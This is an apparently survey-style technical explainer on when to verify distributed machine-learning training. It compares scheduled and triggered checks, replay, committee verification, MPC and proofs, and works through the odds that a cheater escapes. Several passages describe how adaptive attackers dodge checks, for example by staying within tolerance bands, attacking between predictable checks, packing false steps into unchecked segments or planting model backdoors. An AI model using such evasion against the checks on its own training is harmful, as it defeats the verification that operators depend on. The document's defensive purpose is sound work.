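# When to verify distributed training: scheduled checks, triggered checks and the attacks each can miss

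## What gets checked in distributed training, and when

Distributed training splits the training of one machine-learning model across many machines, because the largest models need more computation than any single machine can supply. Every machine's results flow into the same model, so one machine that returns wrong results can spoil the work of all the others. This can happen because its owner is malicious or skips work to save money, or because a chip is broken. Whoever runs the training can check a machine by repeating its work and comparing the results. Repeating everything would at least double the computation, so they check only some of the work and have to decide when. One policy schedules checks at regular intervals or at random, regardless of what happens during training. Another triggers a check when a signal that takes little computation to monitor looks wrong.

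### One round of training

A neural network is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training data. It does this using the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters slightly against the gradient lowers the loss.

Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, describe the simplest distributed version. A coordinator (they call it the master) holds the current parameters w(t). It draws m data points at random and divides them among n workers. Each worker computes the gradients for its own points and sends them back. The coordinator averages all m gradients into a single gradient g(t) and updates the model:

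w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. The next round starts from w(t+1).

Averaging makes a single bad worker dangerous. If n workers have equal weight and one of them adds an error e to its report, the average moves by e/n. Nothing in the procedure limits e, so a worker can move the average by any amount by sending an error n times as large. One malicious worker can therefore stop the whole run from converging, as Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*.

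Real systems depart from this scheme in two ways that affect checking. First, many have no central machine, because its traffic would grow with the number of workers until it could not keep up. The workers instead run an "all-reduce", a procedure that averages their gradients and gives each worker the result, so they share the coordinator's role. Second, many systems let workers take several steps alone between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model of 72 billion parameters over the internet this way. Each participant took 30 steps on its own copy of the model, subtracted the new parameters from the old ones and sent a compressed version of the difference. The 30 steps took 20 minutes and the exchange about 70 seconds. A step (one adjustment of the parameters) is therefore different from a round (one exchange), and a coordinator that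 receives only the difference cannot tell which of the 30 steps went wrong.

### Who distrusts whom

In a data centre, one company owns every machine, so it has good reason to expect hardware faults but none to expect deliberate cheating. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), and the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). GPU or memory faults caused most of them. Because these failures stopped the run, the operator could replace the faulty part and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A chip that keeps running but returns wrong numbers is harder to deal with.

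Federated learning trains a model on data that stay with their owners, such as phone users or hospitals. The survey *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) lists the threats that clients pose to a server: they may lie about their data, poison the model, or free-ride by sending back an old update or random numbers. The server, in turn, may extract private information from the clients' updates or send them a forged average. Because the clients' data must stay private, the server cannot check an update by repeating the client's computation.

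Google has recently moved gradient computation, and with it the problem of checking that computation, from phones to servers. In its older system, phones computed the gradients, and cryptography limited what an untrusted server could learn from them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data and servers compute the gradients inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. That proof replaces repeating the computation to check it. It covers only the program, so it would not detect a phone that uploads invented data.

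Open networks accept contributors whom the organisers don't know. Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on the machines of 330 contributors, mostly consumer GPUs, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. To limit how far they had to trust contributors, the organisers kept the first and last stages of the model on their own cloud machines and used a gatekeeper program to verify each newcomer's software. Covenant-72B, which had at least 70 participants over the run, used a validator to score submissions in every round. The validator ran quick checks on everyone and, for a sample of participants, measured whether the loss fell when it applied their update. It also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, to catch participants who copied someone else's work.

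When the training data are public, anyone can repeat anyone else's computation, but the people checking may be untrustworthy too. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore discourage false accusations. When one participant accuses another of sending false gradients, all the others recompute them and ban the accuser if the gradients are correct.

In outsourced training, one hired provider does the whole computation. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) study a case in *OVIG* where a model owner pays a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider may cut corners to save money or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs set off. It must first commit to its results by publishing cryptographic fingerprints that it cannot change later. A committee then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scheme for research,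 in which one scientist trains the model and another verifies the training. In these settings the coordinator only decides what to check, since it has nothing to combine.

### Bad updates, skipped work and faulty chips

A worker that sends bad updates is called Byzantine, meaning that it may depart from its instructions in any way. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, consider three aims for such a worker: to keep the model from converging, to plant a backdoor, or to pass off a model as trained without doing any training. Whatever the aim, the coordinator can compare the worker's update with others from the same round. Most of those presumably come from honest workers, so the bad update may stand out.

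A dishonest provider controls the hardware, the data and the records, so there are no honest participants to compare it with. Su and colleagues tested providers that dropped part of each batch of data, reused stale gradients, computed at lower precision than promised, or tampered with the data on its way into training. Nguyen and colleagues also consider providers that train on forbidden data, or that skip training and fabricate the record. Some of these methods save the provider money. A provider that skips a tenth of the work profits even if the model comes out nearly as good, so the harm to the customer may not show up in the model's loss.

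The third threat is accidental. Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure that emerges as training grows in scale. It is rare even then. The detection system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It is also intermittent. When the researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on one GPU known to be faulty, only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the failed calculation about 920,000 times, which produced three different wrong answers: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. The error appeared only when the inputs fell within certain numerical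 ranges.

Testing chips beforehand does not catch every defective one. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster and reports that standard synthetic tests miss over 60% of defective devices. Lei and colleagues report that one commercial diagnostic suite finds about 70%. The figures concern different tests, so they need not conflict. Some chips also become defective after testing, since the defects often arise with age, according to *SDCs in the Wild*.

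For the timing of checks, the most important distinction is between faults and the other two threats, because only an attacker can choose when to act and how large a change to make based on the checking rule. If the coordinator checks every hundredth step and the workers know it, an attacker can behave well on those steps and cheat on the other ninety-nine, while a fault is as likely to fall on a checked step as on any other. If the coordinator instead investigates whenever the gradient grows beyond some limit, a fault may produce an enormous value and trigger a check at once, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay under it. Su and colleagues tested their own system against an attacker that knew the acceptance rule, kept its changes within it, and pushed as far as it could towards the behaviour it wanted.

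Verifiers usually stop attackers from timing attacks around checks by keeping the checks secret in advance. Gorbunov and colleagues choose which participants to check at random, after everyone has committed to their gradients, so attackers can't know beforehand which steps will go unchecked. Zhang and Yu describe TrustFL, a federated system in which clients must declare the training rounds they have finished before they learn whether anyone will verify those rounds. Randomness gives less protection against attackers who choose the size of their attacks to avoid detection, because any limit on deviation has to allow for honest variation, and an attacker can stay within that limit.

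A faulty chip usually gets a calculation right when it repeats it, so a repeat may pass a chip that should be discarded. But every fault that Lei and colleagues detected was permanent and recurred on the same device, so a check that missed it once would have had other chances to catch it. An attacker, however, may strike only once. A detection rate measured on faults is therefore a poor estimate of how often a check would catch attackers, especially those who study the defence, and testing on attackers who ignore the defence does little to resolve that last problem. Han and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, though they suggest how to extend their method to those who do.

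### Scheduled and triggered checks

A full check is a compute-intensive test of whether a piece of training is correct. The most common form is replay, which means rerunning some steps from a saved state and comparing the results. A scheduled check is a full check whose timing does not depend on how the training looks. Scheduled checks may happen at fixed intervals or at random. If they are random, the check rate q is the probability that any given step gets a full check.

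For triggered checks, the coordinator tracks a monitor at every step or round. The monitor is a quantity that takes little compute to measure, such as the loss, the norm (overall size) of the gradient or the norm of the global model's parameters. The coordinator sets a tolerance band, the range it treats as normal, and runs a full check when the monitor leaves that band. Scheduled and triggered checks can also be combined. Gupta and Vaidya, for example, propose random checks whose rate rises with the observed loss.

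Triggered checking has no settled name, and the existing names cover different things. In Han and colleagues' "conditionally activated" detection, a quick comparison with the previous round switches on a stricter comparison between clients, and neither stage repeats any training. Gupta and Vaidya use "reactive redundancy" for a scheme in which several workers compute the same gradients and, if the copies disagree, the coordinator assigns the work to more workers to find out who was wrong. The trigger is a failed check that itself takes a fair amount of computation. Lei and colleagues' "sense-then-verify" comes closest to the definition above. Lightweight sensors run alongside the training, and only the calculations they flag get a conclusive test.

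Event-triggered communication, despite its similar name to triggered checks, determines when machines send messages without testing whether those messages are correct. In *Event-Triggered Gossip for Distributed Learning* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), each machine sends its model to its neighbours only when the model has drifted far enough from the last copy it sent. Until then, the neighbours reuse the old copy. In simulations on a small image dataset, this cut transmissions by about 72% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

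Any policy for timing checks has to balance four quantities, one of which is the amount of computation used for checking. Gupta and Vaidya measure this with computation efficiency, the number of gradients used to update the model divided by the total number the workers compute. Without checking, the efficiency is 1.

A false alarm is a trigger that fires although nobody tampered with anything and nothing broke. Its effect depends on what the coordinator does next. If the coordinator runs a full check that clears the worker, it has wasted only the computation for that check. If it excludes the worker on the alarm alone, as may happen in federated learning, where the server cannot repeat the work, an honest participant is removed. Nguyen and colleagues use this harsher sense, defining the error as the rejection of an honest run, and note that a stricter test catches more cheats but also rejects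 more honest work.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an attack or fault and its detection. It matters because later steps build on the damaged model. To undo the damage, the coordinator has to return to a checkpoint from before the attack or fault and repeat every step since. When the verifier sees the work only after the run has ended, as in *SciCheck*, the delay lasts until the end of the run, and the coordinator may have to retrain from the start if the work is rejected.

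A missed attack is tampering that the coordinator never detects, or detects only when its effect can't be undone. A training run stops after a fixed number of steps, so a backdoor planted near the end may still be there when it stops. Gupta and Vaidya argue that a worker that eventually stops sending false gradients does no harm, because their training method converges from any starting point. That holds for their goal, which is to reach a minimum of the loss in the long run rather than within a fixed number of steps.

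### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, fully checking a step takes as much computation as running it, and the coordinator may use 1% of the run's computation for verification. This allows 1,000 full checks, one for every hundred steps, and lowers Gupta and Vaidya's computation efficiency from 1 to about 0.99.

A run of 100,000 steps is realistic, since Covenant-72B ran for more than 110,000 local steps. At that project's pace, the run would take about 49 days, and the thousand checks would occupy the same machines for about 11 hours. A budget of 1% is tight but plausible. Lei and colleagues' system slowed production training by 0.86%, though it looks only for hardware faults. The example favors the coordinator by assuming that the monitor adds no overhead and that a full check always gives the right verdict on the step it covers. Neither assumption is quite true in practice,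 partly because floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware even when everyone is honest.

Suppose an attack begins at step 40,000 and the coordinator detects it at step 40,250, a detection delay of 250 steps. If the last clean checkpoint is from step 39,500, the coordinator has to discard 750 steps of work, equivalent to three quarters of the entire verification budget.

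On a schedule, the coordinator can spread the thousand checks evenly, one every hundred steps, or check each step at random with probability q = 0.01. The total number of checks is therefore known, exactly or approximately, before the run starts. With a trigger, the coordinator runs a check only when the monitored value leaves its expected band, so how long the thousand checks last depends on how often honest training pushes the value outside that band.

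## Choosing the full check and working out its cost

The 100,000-step example assumed that each full check takes one step of computation and always gives the right verdict. Few real checks take so little computation or are so reliable. A coordinator that doesn't trust any single worker needs several to repeat the work, and one that saves the training state only occasionally has to replay every step from the last saved state up to the one it wants to check. Honest machines also return slightly different numbers, so the coordinator has to decide how much difference to accept.

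### Duplicated gradients

The simplest full check gives the same data points to several workers and compares the gradients they return. It needs no saved state, because every worker already holds the current parameters. But it requires workers to share data, which rules it out for most federated learning.

Suppose that at most f workers are bad. If f+1 workers compute each gradient, at least one of them is honest, so any false value will differ from at least one other copy. The coordinator can't tell from the disagreement alone which workers sent false values, so in the scheme of Gupta and Vaidya it gives the disputed data point to f more workers. Of the 2f+1 copies, at least f+1 are honest and form a majority. The coordinator uses the majority's value and expels the workers who sent anything else. Detection alone reduces the computation efficiency to 1/(f+1), and a round in which every gradient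 needs the extra copies has an efficiency of 1/(2f+1).

With f = 2 and a round that uses 100 data points, detection requires 300 gradients instead of 100, so a third of the work is useful. If a bad worker falsifies one gradient, two more workers recompute that point and the total rises to 302. If the bad workers falsify everything, the total is 500 and a fifth of the work is useful. That can happen in at most two rounds, because each such round exposes at least one bad worker. After the first expulsion, two copies are enough for detection, and after the second the coordinator can stop checking. Bad workers who want to waste the coordinator's computation therefore do best by behaving honestly, so that every round continues to require three copies of each gradient.

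Gupta and Vaidya avoid most of this waste by checking only some rounds, at rate q. They show that the expected efficiency is at least 1 − q · 2f/(2f+1), or 0.992 for f = 2 and q = 0.01. Because this figure averages the efficiency of separate rounds, it understates the added computation. A round with five copies adds four rounds' worth of work, so checking 1% of rounds can add up to 4% to the total computation, or 2% if the copies agree. In the 100,000-step run, a coordinator that allows for two bad workers can therefore run about 500 checks within its 1% budget if the copies agree, half as many as in the example.

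Within a checked round, the mathematical guarantee holds against any attacker, even one that knows the scheme, as long as no more than f workers are bad. If f = 2 and three bad workers receive the same data point, they can return the same false gradient and pass the check. The comparison also assumes that honest workers return identical numbers, which they often don't.

### Replay between checkpoints

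A replay must use the same data as the original run, in the same order. It must start from a saved state that includes the parameters, the random seeds and anything the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) carries over from earlier steps.

Honest replays differ because computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card can also change the order in which machines add up their gradients. Moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128 shifted the loss by more than a defective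 GPU did, so an operator may learn little from a replay on a different number of machines.

One solution is to make training deterministic, so that every healthy machine produces exactly the same bits. ByteDance does this in production training by fixing the random seeds, the GPU routines and the order of communication. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed step time by less than 0.01%. The method works because one company controls all the machines. When the GPU models differ, a verifier can instead record how the original machine rounded its calculations and round the same way. Su and colleagues estimate that this would add 4.75 times as much computation as their own system, OVIG, and need about 1,149 times the storage.

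OVIG accepts small differences instead. The provider saves its training state every s steps, and a committee replays randomly chosen intervals between saved states. Each member reruns the s steps from the saved starting state to get its own final parameters. It then computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one at its own final parameters and one at the provider's, and compares them coordinate by coordinate.

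A calibration before the job starts sets the limits on acceptable differences. Su and colleagues replayed a short stretch of honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and kept the largest difference for each coordinate. They recorded the percentiles of those differences, from the 1st to the maximum, in both absolute and relative terms. They then multiplied each percentile by a safety factor of 3 to get its limit. A provider fails the check if its differences exceed the limit at any percentile.

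Earlier replay methods checked only the distance between the two sets of final parameters. An attacker who knows the permitted distance can use all of it to change the few parameters that matter for its goal. Su and colleagues' adaptive attacker mixed a second gradient, aimed at a chosen wrong answer, into the honest one and used as much of it as each check allowed. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the distance check stopped every attack when s was 1 and none when s was 2,000. On an image classifier, it let 60% of attacks succeed even when s was 1. No attack succeeded against OVIG's percentile boundary at any interval length tested. This is better evidence than a test against attackers who don't adapt to the check, but all the adaptive attacks used the same strategy, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

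Without the safety factor, a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433%). Reusing a boundary on different data was riskier. Even with the safety factor, a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals (1.1%) of training on general instructions, though one calibrated on general instructions rejected no honest intervals of training on mathematics. In OVIG, a provider loses its payment and part of its deposit if a single interval is rejected. If rejections were independent, a committee that replayed 25 intervals with a 1.1% rejection rate would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time.

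Su and colleagues calculated how much computation verification by a committee of five would add to a million-step fine-tuning run that updated 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. At s = 2,000, replaying 1% of the intervals added 3.1% to the computation of unverified training, replaying 5% added 14.3%, and replaying 10% added 28.4%. These figures leave out the initial calibration. Shortening the intervals to s = 1 raised the total for replaying 5% to 16.5 times that of unverified training, because the committee had to load and authenticate the states for 50,000 separate intervals.

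Longer intervals also save storage. Raising s from 1 to 2,000 reduced the provider's stored evidence from 90.60 TiB to 46.48 GiB, with each saved state taking about 95 MiB. The states are this small because the run updated only a small part of the model. Saving every parameter of a 72-billion-parameter model at four bytes each takes 288 GB, so a 100,000-step run that kept a copy every 100 steps would need about 288 TB, even without the optimizer's data.

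Saving the training state often takes little time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that saving it at every step slowed training by less than 0.9%, because each machine wrote to its own memory and to that of other machines while training continued. The main burden is storing the copies long enough for someone to check them.

The interval between saved states also sets the smallest check the coordinator can run. With a saved state every 100 steps, a coordinator limited to 1,000 replayed steps can check ten intervals, rather than 1,000 single steps spread over the run. If five committee members each replay every selected interval, it can check two.

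### Checks on private data

Replay requires the training data, which federated clients keep private. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts OVIG's method by replaying the work inside secure multi-party computation (MPC). MPC splits the data into random-looking shares and distributes them among several machines, which compute on them together without any machine seeing the data. Each client commits to its data before training and to each gradient before a random draw selects the steps to replay. For a selected step, the client sends shares of its data to a committee, which recomputes the gradient and compares it with the client's. MPC represents numbers differently from a GPU, so this check also needs a calibrated boundary.

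Too little calibration makes the boundary much too strict. Su and colleagues calibrated a boundary for the language model BERT on texts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and applied it to texts of 64 tokens. It rejected 32.4% of honest work after 20 calibration steps, 4.1% after 50, and none after 100.

The timing test used five clients and a network of about 62,000 parameters, less than a millionth the size of Covenant-72B. Excluding communication, verifying all 5,000 gradients in MPC would take an estimated 1,920 seconds, and verifying a random 1% of them would take about 19. No adaptive attack on a replayed step succeeded in the OPFL tests. But a client that trains correctly on poisoned data passes, because the check only establishes that the gradient was computed correctly from the data the client committed to.

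A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for replay. The worker produces a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed computation, and anyone can verify the proof quickly without seeing the data. Producing the proof is slow. Su and colleagues estimate that it would take between 12,190 and 16,090 seconds for the OPFL workload, extrapolating from published measurements on other hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

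Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof does not cover how the trainer obtained the model, so a model with a backdoor that the test texts don't trigger would pass.

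Checking every update in every round becomes practical if the check covers only whether the update satisfies a public rule, such as a limit on its norm. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022), clients verify one another's updates this way without seeing them. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds. Each client's work grows with the number of clients, the number of malicious clients the system must withstand and the size of the model. The guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. An update can satisfy the rule without coming from honest training, so this kind of check is closer to a monitor than to a full check. In the OPFL tests, up to 89.5% of adaptive attacks on a small image network succeeded against a similar norm limit.

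### Faults that do not recur

In OVIG and OPFL, the committee compares a recorded result with a newly computed one. If a healthy machine computes the new result, the comparison reveals any large enough error in the record, however rarely the fault occurs. Finding which of several thousand GPUs caused an error is harder, because the defective chip usually has to fail again during the test.

Standard tests often don't make a defective GPU fail. Of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed at ByteDance, the vendor's diagnostic tools found 30%, a common stress test found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5%. Many of the chips failed only on particular operations and ranges of numbers, which the tests did not reproduce.

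SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, replays the real training job instead. It starts when something looks wrong, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash, and works in two stages:

1. The system splits the cluster into two halves that each hold complete copies of the model, and gives both the same data. It compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between successive sections of the model. If one group of machines differs from the rest, the operator removes that group and resumes training from the latest verified checkpoint. If there is no majority, a third copy on spare machines settles the matter. This stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour.
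2. Away from the main job, the suspect group and a healthy group replay the faulty step. The system compares their intermediate results layer by layer until it finds the first difference, which identifies the GPU. This takes less than another hour.

Both stages depend on deterministic training, because without it two healthy groups would also differ. Even with it, a replay can miss the fault. Zheng and colleagues repeated the job that had raised the alarm and counted how often each defective GPU went wrong again. The rate ranged from 100% of replays to 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If a fault recurs with probability p in each replay, the chance that k independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, 100 replays miss the fault 37% of the time. Bringing that risk below 5% takes about 300 replays for p = 1% and about 300 million at the lowest rate.

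Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found every confirmed defective GPU, but this excludes any defective GPUs that were never confirmed. In a more informative test with deliberately injected errors, it found 91% of the faults, after three steps on average. More detailed measurement doesn't necessarily help. Recording results after every GPU operation added 684% to the running time. In a separate test, heavy instrumentation lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs, apparently because it changed the timing of their calculations.

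An earlier ByteDance method, which Wan and colleagues describe, also relied on the fault recurring. It divided the machines into groups in two different ways and replayed the job once for each division. The faulty machine was the one in the failing group both times. With 24 machines in groups of four, two rounds are enough to single out one machine, but a fault with a 50% chance of appearing in each round appears in both only a quarter of the time. Operators needed this method for 1.23% of failures in 19 large training jobs, because simpler measures such as restarting or removing a machine resolved most of the others.

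Rare faults also do more damage before anyone identifies them. Zheng and colleagues estimated the damage from a defective GPU according to how often its errors visibly changed the loss. The last two columns give this damage as a share of a full training run. A polluted checkpoint is one saved after the corruption began.

| How often the error shows | Expected steps | Polluted checkpoints | Retraining | Diagnosis |
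|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 0.110% | 2.90% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.510% | 29.0% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.510% | 290% |

The diagnosis column assumes repeated replay by the usual software method, without SDCHunter. In the last row, finding one bad GPU takes almost as much computation as training three models. Zheng and colleagues call the retraining figures optimistic. A coordinator that keeps only its last few checkpoints may have no clean one left by the time the bad GPU is found.

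### Pricing a check

A coordinator can compare checks by converting most of the resources they use into training steps. The 100,000-step run is again the example, with a saved state every 100 steps and a budget of 1,000 steps.

1. Computation: multiply the number of replayed steps by the number of machines or committees that repeat them, then add the time for loading and comparing states. One trusted checker needs at least 100 steps for each interval, and a committee of five needs 500.
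2. Storage: multiply the size of a saved state by the number of states that must remain available until the last possible check. This cost depends on the size of the model and the length of the interval, and it arises even if the coordinator never runs a check.
3. Pauses: count the time during which the main run stands still. Wan and colleagues report that restarting a job on 10,000 GPUs often takes more than ten minutes. At Covenant-72B's pace of about 42 seconds a step, a ten-minute pause costs 14 steps. That is a modest addition to a 100-step replay, but it is fourteen times the price of checking a single step.
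4. Honest rejections: multiply the rejection rate by the number of checks and by the cost of each rejection. At 0.433% per interval, ten checks have about a 4% chance of rejecting honest work at least once. If a second 100-step replay settles the dispute, the expected cost is about four steps. If a rejection voids the whole job, the expected loss is about 4% of the run, four times the checking budget.
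5. Missed problems: divide the price of a check by the probability that it detects a problem in the work it covers. If a 100-step replay with a 14-step pause detects 91% of faults, each detection costs about 125 steps of checking, even when every replayed interval contains a fault.

The detection rate in the last step must be the rate for the threat that the coordinator expects. SDCHunter's 91% applies to injected hardware errors, not to an attacker that knows the acceptance rule. The division also works only if a second check has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. That may be true of an intermittent fault, but an attacker that always stays within the boundary will pass every replay.

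## Checking on a schedule: fixed intervals and random steps

With a schedule, the coordinator can work out the average detection delay before training starts. Whether the checks catch an attacker depends on how many steps the attacker must tamper with and whether it can predict which steps the coordinator will check. Hardware faults occur regardless of when the checks happen, so the coordinator can use past error rates to calculate the best interval for catching them.

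### Cost and delay

Suppose a check takes as much computation as c training steps. Checking every T steps then adds an average of c/T steps' worth of computation per training step, and checking each step at random with probability q adds an average of qc. The two policies add the same average amount of computation when q = 1/T.

To compare the delays of fixed and random schedules, suppose an attack or fault corrupts every step once it begins, and a check always recognises a corrupted step. If the coordinator checks every T steps, the next check comes between 0 and T − 1 steps after the corruption starts. If the starting step is unrelated to the schedule, these delays are equally likely and average (T − 1)/2, or about T/2. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (Fasi, Langou and colleagues, 2015) gives the same upper limit of T − 1 for programs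 that solve equations by repeated approximation.

If the coordinator checks each step with probability q, the first corrupted step it checks is the attack's nth with probability (1 − q)^(n−1) · q, because it has to skip n − 1 corrupted steps and then check one. The mean of n is 1/q. Using the same computation as one fixed check every T steps means setting q to 1/T, so random checks take about T steps on average to find a problem that fixed checks find in T/2. Random checks take longer because the gaps between them are uneven, and an attack is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

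In the 100,000-step run, a thousand single-step checks give a mean detection delay of about 50 steps on a fixed schedule and 100 on a random one. The delay never exceeds 99 steps on the fixed schedule, but under random checks one attack in twenty lasts about 300 steps or more. If each check replays 100 steps, the same amount of computation allows only ten checks, and the mean delays grow to about 5,000 steps on the fixed schedule and 10,000 on the random one.

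A compromise is to divide the run into blocks of 100 steps and check one random step in each. The mean delay before the next check is then about 58 steps, and the longest is 198. But a worker that notices the check in a block can cheat for the rest of that block without being checked.

### Keeping the schedule unpredictable

These averages assume that the attack starts without regard to the schedule. A worker that knows a fixed schedule can attack between checks, and keeping the interval secret helps only until the worker notices two checks, because it can then calculate the rest. With independent random draws, the chance of a check on the next step is still q, however many checks the worker has noticed.

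The draw must also come after the worker has committed to its result, or the worker could behave well only on the checked steps.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in a system for training on private data. The company doing the training has promised to add random noise to the gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out. Ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, while a trusted execution environment on the main processor holds the model and adds the noise. The environment waits until the GPU has submitted its gradient, then secretly decides at random whether to recompute it, with a 10% chance of doing so.

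The recomputation runs in the background while training continues, and the trusted processor certifies the model only after every selected step has passed. At this check rate, the system increased the training time of several language models by 4.4% to 14.9%. Training entirely inside the trusted processor would have taken 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary training.

When no single machine is trusted, the participants have to make the random draw together. In BTARD, the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, they first commit to their gradients and then run a coin-tossing procedure whose result no participant can predict or influence. Each participant broadcasts only three numbers for the draw, however large the model is.

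A client who hires a cloud provider can go further and put off all checks until the end. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the provider adapts a model that the client never sees. The provider divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and records fingerprints of the numbers at the edges of each block. The client later chooses blocks for a trusted processor to recompute. Recording the fingerprints slowed the training of two language models by 11% to 36%, depending on the block size.

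If the client checks during training, the provider can see when the trusted processor is busy and may learn how often and where the client tends to check. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the provider has committed to everything, although this makes the detection delay as long as possible.

### The chance of escape

Now consider a worker that tampers only occasionally. If it falsifies each step independently with probability p, and the coordinator checks each step with probability q, a given step exposes the worker with probability qp. The chance that it escapes for t steps is

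(1 − qp)^t

Gupta and Vaidya use this formula to show that the coordinator will, with near certainty, eventually catch a worker that keeps tampering. With q = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the worker's chance of escaping detection for 10,000 steps is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7%. On average, the coordinator catches the worker after 2,000 steps, about 100 of which the worker has falsified.

If the coordinator checks each step independently with probability q, a worker that falsifies m steps escapes detection with probability (1 − q)^m, regardless of how long the run is or how the falsified steps are spread over it. At q = 0.01, a single falsified step escapes 99% of the time. To catch a worker with 95% probability, the coordinator needs a check rate of roughly 3/m when m is large. A 1% rate is enough against attacks that need 300 steps or more, but an attack of 50 steps requires about 6%, and a single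 falsified step requires 95%.

Ge and colleagues chose their 10% rate by asking how many false steps a dishonest company would need. They tested three attacks that steer the private model towards one trained without noise, placing the false steps where they had the most effect. With 50 false steps, the attacks improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. At a 10% rate, the chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps is 99.5%.

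That reasoning applies to a company that wants a better model. It doesn't extend to a company trying to expose one person's data, because under Ge and colleagues' worst-case bound, a few false steps could increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds.

If a check recognises a tampered step only with probability d, the effective check rate falls from q to qd. That rate is zero for a worker that stays within the tolerance for rounding differences. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the small differences found on checked steps and stop the run when the total passes a limit. The worker doesn't know which steps are checked, so it can't keep the total low while deviating a lot elsewhere. For their GPT-2 models, the chance that a run passes with hidden deviations worth more than 9.5 full-sized false gradients is at most 5%.

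### Checking segments instead of steps

When the coordinator replays whole segments, it is easier to count from its side. If a share s of the segments is bad and the coordinator picks k of them at random, each pick misses with probability 1 − s, and all of them miss with probability

(1 − s)^k

In an example from Jin and colleagues, a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten at random. The provider escapes detection with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The exact figure is slightly lower because the client never picks the same block twice.

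Checking whole segments lets an attacker lower its risk of being caught by concentrating its false steps in a few of them. Suppose it needs 100 false steps in the 100,000-step run, and the coordinator replays ten of the 1,000 segments. The attacker escapes about 35% of the time if it puts one false step in each of 100 segments, but 99% of the time if it puts all 100 in one segment. Checking 1,000 single steps instead would take the same computation, and the attacker would escape about 37% of the time wherever it put the false steps. Shorter segments therefore protect better against this attacker for the same computation, although they require the provider to save its state more often.

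The same thing happens when an attack is brief. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that alters a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, at a single point in training. They calculate that if each block covers four layers and eight steps, the client would have to check half of all blocks to have a 50% chance of finding the change.

### Random checks among many workers

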